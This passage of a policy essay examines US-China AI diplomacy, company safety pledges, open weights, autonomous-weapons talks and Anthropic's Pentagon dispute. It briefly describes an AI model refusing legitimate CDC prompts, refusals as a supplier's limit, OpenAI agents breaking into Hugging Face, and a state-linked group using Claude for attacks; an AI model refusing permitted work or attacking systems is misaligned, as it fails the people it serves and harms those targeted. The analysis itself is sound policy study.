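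Since then, there have been signs that companies are acting more carefully. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that the Kimi models had new limits on offensive hacking. The commitments may not have caused either step, since Chinese regulators were raising similar concerns in the same months.

American and Chinese developers have made similar promises, but mostly not to each other. An American official can read what DeepSeek signed in 2024 and see that it resembles what OpenAI signed, but cannot tell from the documents whether either company kept its word.

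### Bans, copying and named hackers

American companies have done other things that made relations worse, often for defensible reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms based in China or certain other countries, wherever the customer operated. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or to build competing systems. OpenAI had cut off access from within China in 2024.

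Anthropic's rule limits the company's conduct in words clear enough for an outsider to spot a breach, as an unofficial confidence-building measure might. But the rule reassures Washington while disadvantaging Beijing. Chinese officials have long objected that such restrictions use trade and technology for political ends, and other governments share part of this complaint. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched that July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

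The dispute over copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic, which also had a commercial reason to object, said that copied models could spread dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

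In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Beijing has rejected accusations of theft. Critics in China and elsewhere add that distillation is common in the industry, and that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Their charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it does not excuse the use of false accounts. Two of the three companies Anthropic named, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had also signed safety commitments, so Americans who believe the accusation have less reason to trust those commitments.

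American companies also publicly link hackers to the Chinese state. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed with high confidence to be state-sponsored had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Anthropic wanted other defenders to prepare for similar attacks. China usually responds to such reports by saying that it opposes hacking and that its accusers lack proof. Some Western security specialists also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone else to check the claim.

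Publicly naming an attacker can deter the next attack, and nobody expects a victim to keep quiet for the sake of diplomacy. But a company with this kind of evidence normally takes it to its own government, its competitors or the public, so Chinese officials first hear of the matter as an accusation. The new incident channel could let officials ask questions before publication. Bessent's remarks on his return from Shenzhen about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks suggest that it may not be used that way soon.

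### Can a rival learn from open models and safety reports?

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's help. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and publish safety reports instead. Supporters of each approach consider it a form of transparency.

The best argument for open weights is that a suspicious government can test the models itself. The UN space experts wanted other parties to be able to confirm a measure, and a downloaded model meets that requirement better than any document. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which earns its money by hosting open models, adds that openness gives more people the means to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company in July 2026, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using them to respond, so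 they fought the attack with an open Chinese model.

The opposing argument is that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall a dangerous model. If the two governments' main shared fear is that terrorists or criminals will obtain a powerful model, as Bessent suggested in May 2026, an open release adds to the problem the talks are supposed to solve. Chinese specialists disagree about how far to take this argument. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai accepts that the two countries should cooperate on high-risk uses, but warns against treating open-source models in general as a security matter. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

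Openness can also give a rival material for criticism. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models and found them much easier to hijack than American ones. The commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. DeepSeek's openness gave Washington accurate information that reduced its confidence.

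Published safety reports have produced at least one encouraging result. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his own company's. The lab and Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing such risks, and a technical report on it covers more than 20 models and seven kinds of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. When two teams that do not trust each other get similar results from similar tests, each has some reason to believe that the other takes the danger seriously, which was the point on which the 2024 Geneva meeting broke down.

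Outsiders often cannot check an AI company's safety report, and even if they believe it, it may alarm them. In May 2026 a state-linked Chinese think tank cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, as an example of how fast the risks were growing.

The two forms of disclosure answer different questions, and neither answers the ones that matter most in a military rivalry.

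| What a rival government might ask | Open weights | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| What can this model do? | It can test for itself | It can read the company's account |
| What could someone do after removing the safeguards? | It can test for itself | Only what the company chose to test and publish |
| What stronger models has the company not released? | No answer | Sometimes a partial answer |
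| What has the developer's government done with the model? | No answer | Usually no answer |

### Can a company speak for its country?

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules on AI. Amodei wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then create a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

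President Trump disagreed. On 22 September he had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". A Chinese diplomat who had taken Amodei's speech for American policy would have been badly misled, though partly right on one point, because Bessent had just proposed an alert mechanism between the two countries. Roytburg sees this proposal as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy differs from its public position.

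The companies also give different messages to different audiences. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although they seem to face the fiercest pressure from one another. Officials in Beijing who read those statements may reasonably wonder whether a company that calls for cooperation in New York is also seeking an advantage over China in Washington.

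Chinese companies have the opposite problem. They make their promises through a body close to a ministry, so the promises are better evidence of official policy but worse evidence of what the companies would do if the policy changed. Cai insists that China will not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. That position would probably rule out adopting an American company's testing standard, however good, unless Chinese developers had helped write it.

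Governments need to involve the companies because few officials understand the models as well as the people who build them. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people able to evaluate models in both countries often lack political authority. It adds that an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" without capable agencies behind it. Singer wants Washington to work closely with developers while keeping in mind that they have their own interests. He thinks the two sides should compare how they organise teams that attack models, but should not reveal the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. They want the talks to remain a modest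 exchange of good practice and exclude export controls.

A company can speak with authority about its own models and accidents. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials using the new channel would depend on the developer to supply its records quickly.

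## Can companies set limits on the military use of AI?

System cards, safety frameworks and open models reveal little about how a country's armed forces use AI, which is what a rival government most wants to know. Some companies have tried to limit that use themselves, by pledging not to build certain weapons or by applying their usage policies (rules on what customers may do with a product) to military customers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule. In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to make Anthropic give up two of its limits, and the resulting lawsuits produced an unusually detailed public record of how such limits work.

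### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human intervening. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The treaty has 128 parties, and any of them can block a decision.

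In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to work out what an agreement might contain. In March 2026 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but gives a detailed account of how the wording changed at the existing treaty's review conference that November.

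Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States and Russia then pressed for weaker language, and the majority gave way in stages.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
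| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", a term that seemed to puzzle the delegates |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. The expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

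The two governments gave different reasons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

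Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)). Its president and the UN secretary-general had asked governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2026. Several delegates repeated that call at a meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Thöni is right about the rule, but "elaborating" a text whose status is undecided is close to what the experts had already been doing for three years.

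### Voluntary declarations between governments

The United States had already written voluntary norms of the kind it favoured in Geneva. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

States that endorse the declaration agree to review new systems for compliance with the law, train the people who use them, test the systems for as long as they are in use and keep the ability to switch them off. These precautions are sensible, but the declaration does not require states to show anyone else that they have taken them. It would therefore do poorly on the confirmation half of the UN space experts' test. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that clause when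 it revised the text in November 2023, a year before Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and researchers attend along with governments. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

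The summits thus lost the United States and China, the two countries whose mutual suspicion matters most, just as the text became more specific. Bessent's televised remark about human involvement in major military operations is probably the closest the two have come to a shared position on AI in conventional war.

### Two pledges about weapons

Companies and researchers had made a firmer promise in July 2018, in a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. Signatories said they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The initial signatories were more than 160 companies and organisations and over 2,000 individuals, including Google DeepMind, its founders and Elon Musk.

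The pledge has no reporting system, and its signatories' later conduct is hard to judge against it. In 2025 Google, which owns DeepMind, dropped its own promise not to develop AI for weapons. Outsiders now have one less reason to assume that DeepMind won't work on autonomous weapons, though the change does not prove that it has. Musk signed as an individual. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones that respond to spoken commands. Whether that would break the pledge depends on whether the drones choose their own human targets, which the companies have not made clear.

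In October 2022, six robot makers made a narrower promise in an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree pledged that they "will not weaponize" their mobile robots or the software that runs them, and will not help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". The letter exempted existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

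The companies that signed the letter said their main worry was that armed robots would make the public distrust all robots. They share a reputation, as King and Lenox described in the chemical industry, and this gives each company a commercial reason to keep its word. The letter is one of the few texts on military technology that American and Chinese companies have signed together.

The pledge has not kept weapons off the signatories' products. In 2023 US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a four-legged robot in a test in California, and the defence news site The War Zone identified the robot as a Unitree model. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog, which also resembled a Unitree product, carrying a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. That could be true, since anyone can buy its robots from a reseller and attach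 a gun to them.

Neither case shows that Unitree broke its promise, but both show that the promise can do little once a robot has been sold. The promise also did not cover competitors such as Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign the letter and had displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle a year before it. Still, outsiders noticed both armed robots because a gun on a robot is visible in a photograph, whereas a photograph would not show that a language model had helped to choose a target.

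### Three companies drop their bans

Developers of general-purpose AI did not need to pledge anything about weapons while their own rules barred armed forces from using their systems. Three of the largest developers changed those rules over 13 months.

| Company | Date | What it changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but kept one on developing weapons | It wanted simpler rules, and some national security work fitted its mission |
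| Meta | November 2024 | Exempted US agencies and their contractors from a ban on military use of its Llama models | American open models should help national security and stay ahead of China's |
| Google | February 2025 | Removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead |

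OpenAI's example of acceptable work was a project with the military research agency DARPA to protect widely used software from hackers. By December 2024 it was also working with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defending against drones. Shooting down a drone is easier to justify than attacking people, but both involve a weapon, so customers and foreign governments could no longer tell clearly from OpenAI's rule against developing weapons what work the company would refuse.

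Meta's ban on military use had already failed to stop the users it was most likely to worry about. Days before Meta exempted the US government from the ban, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that this was unauthorised, but it had published the model's weights, so it could not take the model back or see who was using it. The exemption allowed American military use, which Meta could at least discuss with its customers. Chinese military use remained prohibited, but Meta had no way to stop it.

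Google had made its promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and Palantir later won a $480 million contract for Maven's software. When Google withdrew the promise, two executives explained the decision by writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". One of them was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had signed the 2018 pledge.

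Meta and Google gave competition with other countries, including China, as a reason to lift their limits on military work. The companies are entitled to change their minds, and an American who fears China's armed forces may think they were right to. But Chinese officials could read the same announcements, and the explanations probably reduced whatever reassurance the earlier bans had given abroad more than a silent change would have.

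### What Anthropic's contract allowed and forbade

Anthropic had also loosened its rules for the military but kept two of them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. The order uses "Department of War", the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

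American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition by technical means, and the order calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the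 scoring system could not intervene.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

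Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a practical reason for each limit in emails to a senior official. He wrote that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it preferred.

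Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires.

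The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products.

### The penalties and the two court cases

Hegseth went further than the president and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the armed forces. The department cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

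Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on supply chain security |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on 27 August | Upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |
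| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the defence secretary's job |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found little evidence of a real security fear. The government first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, then conceded that it could not. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after the ban, with one writing "we are very close here", and were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

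Lin also struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, though she accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the ruling. Customer and supplier may each refuse the other's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the contract to punish a refusal.

The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the war the United States was fighting. In April it balanced the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the case from there to the main ruling, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his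 legal or constitutional powers. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's fear makes more sense as an argument about how models are trained than about the two contract clauses Hegseth wanted removed. A usage policy cannot shut a model down, and Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do so from outside. But a model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Any developer's model might refuse an order, including one from a company that had accepted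 "all lawful uses".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

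At the start of December 2026, the designation upheld in Washington still kept Anthropic out of military procurement, but the San Francisco ruling protected its business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

### Who took the work

Within hours of Trump's ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected limits much like Anthropic's, on domestic mass surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. The published wording was looser. It allowed all lawful purposes, and it barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added explicit language on surveillance of Americans.

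A limit that refers to the department's policy changes whenever the policy does, so in practice the clause commits the military to following its own rules. Current policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not a ban on autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite the policy without asking Congress or OpenAI. OpenAI also said that it would keep its safeguards running and have security-cleared staff involved. This could let it know more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic did, though it could tell the public little of it.

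On 31 August, the Pentagon announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and described early use of models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

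Project Maven and GenAI.mil both support the familiar objection that a company which refuses military work only hands it to a competitor. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the military needs just one of five capable suppliers, and that each has an even chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

The military gets what it wants about 97 percent of the time, but that would fall to half if only one supplier were good enough. A single company's limit therefore restrains a military mainly while that company's product is hard to replace.

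Claude was fairly hard to replace. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened Anthropic. The government allowed up to six months for the transition, until late August, but officials were still finishing it in mid-September. Anthropic's refusal thus led to a migration that took the department at least half a year, but the department did not accept the two limits.

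Competitors could have made refusal more effective by insisting on the same terms, and some of their employees wanted them to. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Several technology trade associations also filed a brief, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. But OpenAI and Google had more to gain from the contracts than from solidarity with Anthropic. Industry-wide terms might also have looked like the kind of agreement between competitors that US antitrust law restricts.

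### Should a supplier have a say?

Trump objected that Anthropic wanted to dictate how the military fights. The argument behind this is serious. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and soldiers should not have to consult a supplier's terms of service during a battle. A company may also misjudge a military risk it knows little about.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company claimed expertise in how its own models fail, and suppliers of aircraft and explosives routinely warn their customers about failures. Its position on autonomous weapons was partly a warning of this kind. The argument from democracy is stronger against the rule on surveillance, because there Anthropic objected to existing law as well as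 to Claude's reliability.

But the argument from democracy establishes who commands the armed forces, not whether a company has to sell to them on any terms. Elected representatives could also set the limits. If Congress passed a law on autonomous weapons, every supplier and defence secretary would have to follow it, and "all lawful uses" would exclude whatever Congress had banned. Without such a law, what the phrase permits depends a good deal on how the executive branch interprets existing law.

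The value of a supplier's limit to a foreign government depends on whether anyone can tell that the military is observing it. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could not have assured Beijing, or its own staff, that the military was keeping to the contract. Military use is also largely secret, so a soldier or contractor who reported a breach would risk prosecution for revealing classified information.

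The limits still had some effect. The department probably would not have spent months trying to remove two clauses it felt free to ignore, although it may have cared mostly about the principle that no supplier should have a veto. A developer can also train its model to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals work even on a classified network, where the developer cannot see how the model is used. This is the most dependable limit a supplier can offer, and the judges in Washington found it the most alarming for the same reason.

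The content of the limits mattered less to other countries than the publicity suggested. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans. The policy expressly allowed offensive hacking and intelligence work against foreigners, the uses of an American language model that a rival government has most reason to fear. Only the rule against autonomous warfare would have reassured Chinese officials.

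Foreign officials probably learned more from the dispute than from the policy. They now know that the Pentagon wants every AI supplier to accept any lawful use, and that one leading developer thought its model too unreliable to fire weapons by itself. They also have a sworn record of what the military's version of Claude could and could not do. Official transparency measures rarely produce so much detail. But the information came out because the two sides were suing each other, and it was not reassuring about American intentions.

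### What a government can compel

In June 2026 the US government also made Anthropic stop offering its two most advanced models. The Commerce Department used export controls to force their withdrawal on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order issued that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

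Within four months, the government had threatened to make Anthropic supply a model without restrictions and had made it withdraw two others. The threat probably matters more for confidence between states, because Hegseth never carried it out and no court has ruled on whether the Defense Production Act allows a government to remove an AI model's limits. A foreign government assessing an American company's promise has to consider that Washington might override it.

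American companies have long applied the same reasoning to China, as Anthropic did when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned customers in 2025. A Chinese official could now cite Hegseth's ultimatum in reply. The comparison is incomplete, because Anthropic refused in public, sued its own government and won one of its two cases, and a Chinese developer would have much less chance of doing any of this. An American company's limit is somewhat better protected than a Chinese company's, but that protection depends on judges, and the judges in Washington and San Francisco disagreed.

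## Do industry rules speed up state measures or delay them?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached the courts partly because Congress had passed no law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, which left two clauses in the company's usage policy in place of a statute. Supporters of treaties worry about the reverse, that a company's rules will look good enough for governments to stop pursuing their own. A company practice can affect a state measure in three ways.

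- It can prepare the measure. Officials take over a rule that companies have already tried, as they did with the screening of DNA orders.
- It can supplement the measure by covering details that governments leave open. ISO 24330, the standard for servicing satellites, adds procedures to the general duties in the Outer Space Treaty.
- It can forestall the measure, if legislators or diplomats decide that they no longer need to act.

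The same industry practice may help bring about a law in one country and delay or prevent one in another. The second effect is hard to detect because, when no law is passed, there is no text to study.

### How a promise can keep a law away

Lenox describes self-regulation as a powerful way to forestall government regulation, because it lets an industry show legislators that it polices its own members. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*.

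1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
2. Consumers look at the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising a political campaign.
3. If they organise, they and the companies lobby over how strict the law will be.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how companies can avoid the third step. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and cost the industry 8, and a campaign for it would cost the public 3. Campaigning would leave the public better off by:

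10 − 3 = 7

If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth slightly more than 7 to the public, it has no reason to campaign. If those safeguards cost the companies 5, they save 3 compared with the law, and both sides are better off. In this model, companies keep the public out of politics by treating it better, whereas a company usually keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

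Suppose the campaign would cost 8, because the people affected are scattered or the subject is technical. The public would then gain only 2 on balance by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign with safeguards worth slightly more than 2. If the campaign would cost more than 10, companies don't need to offer any. The public's difficulty in organising may therefore explain both a weak code and the absence of a law.

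Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since people who already belong to a group are easier to mobilise. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. This fits the model, but places with many conservationists may also have had stricter officials or more attentive newspapers, and the data do not show which laws legislators would otherwise have passed.

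The model fits AI less well than chemicals. A filter stays on a chimney after campaigning ends, but an AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework, and four of the leading developers have loosened theirs. The threat of regulation is also weaker in diplomacy, because companies have little reason to try to prevent a treaty that any one state can block. And a bargain that satisfies voters at home may offer nothing to a rival government, which is not part of the model.

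### Private security: a code beside an unfinished treaty

Private military and security companies guard diplomats, convoys and ships, and some train soldiers or fight. Since 2010 a code for these companies has operated alongside UN talks on a treaty, so the industry is a good case for studying all three effects.

In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. An order from the former occupation authority shielded contractors from Iraqi courts. American prosecutors took seven years to convict four of the guards, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

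Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun talks among governments on such companies in 2006. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, finished the Montreux Document. It restates existing law and adds about 70 good practices for states that hire security companies, host their operations or have them based on their territory. It creates no new legal duties. Almost 60 states have since endorsed it, but Russia has not.

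The Montreux Document was for governments, so companies worked with the Swiss government, other states and human rights groups on a code of their own. In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. They agreed that guards would use firearms only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a grave crime threatening life. They also agreed to vet and train guards, report incidents and give victims a way to complain.

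Signing the code cost almost nothing, and more than 700 companies had signed by 2013. That September, an association opened in Geneva to oversee the code, with fees, monitoring and certification. Only about 135 companies joined at the start, and company membership has stayed far below the number that originally signed. The difference gives a rough idea of how many companies wanted to be seen as signatories without being monitored or certified.

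Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of the 12 seats on the association's board, and a decision needs support from all three groups. This arrangement is unusual; the Space Safety Coalition and the Frontier Model Forum, for example, give their critics no votes. The association can visit companies in the field and help victims whose complaints a company has handled unfairly, but it cannot award damages.

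Most of the pressure to follow the code came from customers. The US State Department made membership of the association a condition of bidding for its main contract to guard diplomats, and the United Nations adopted a similar requirement for the armed guards it hires. The Pentagon instead paid for a technical standard, PSC.1, based on the code and the Montreux Document. ISO later published an international version. Pentagon contractors have to follow one of the two standards but do not have to join the association, so a company that works only for the Pentagon can avoid oversight by a board that includes human rights groups.

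Swiss law has gone furthest. Since 2015, it has required companies based in Switzerland to commit to the code before providing security abroad and barred them from taking a direct part in hostilities.

The association has a weaker record on discipline. It has suspended and expelled companies, but most known cases concern missed fees, reports or certification deadlines, not findings that guards had hurt someone. These penalties still matter to a company that needs membership to bid for government work. But a company with other customers can leave, and companies that work for governments hostile to the scheme never had to join. Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries, was never a member.

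The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group on a possible treaty in October 2010, a month before companies signed the code. The United States and the European Union countries on the Council voted against it. Some supporters wanted to forbid states from handing certain tasks, such as combat, to companies. The Council renewed the effort under a new group in 2017, and again in 2020 and 2023, but left open whether the result should be legally binding.

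The code probably made it easier for governments that already opposed a treaty to defend their position. Western governments have cited the code and the Montreux Document as reasons not to have a treaty, but the United States and Britain, home to much of the industry, had opposed the talks before companies signed the code. The code also laid the groundwork for the Swiss law and supplied the terms of American contracts, neither of which required UN agreement.

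### Licences and laws

Regulators can make a recommendation binding by including it in licence conditions. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American satellites because they use radio frequencies. In September 2022 it ruled that satellites in low Earth orbit must come down within five years of finishing their work, replacing a 25-year guideline. The rule took full effect two years later and also covers foreign satellites that serve American customers. The Space Safety Coalition's first code, in 2019, had already encouraged operators of satellites with engines to aim for five years.

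The coalition's code carries no penalty for an operator that endorses it and then leaves a dead satellite in orbit for ten years, but a regulator may fine a licence holder for doing so. In 2023, the FCC fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a satellite well short of its promised disposal orbit, though that case involved an older licence and a higher orbit. Dish could easily afford the fine, but it needs the FCC's approval for future satellites.

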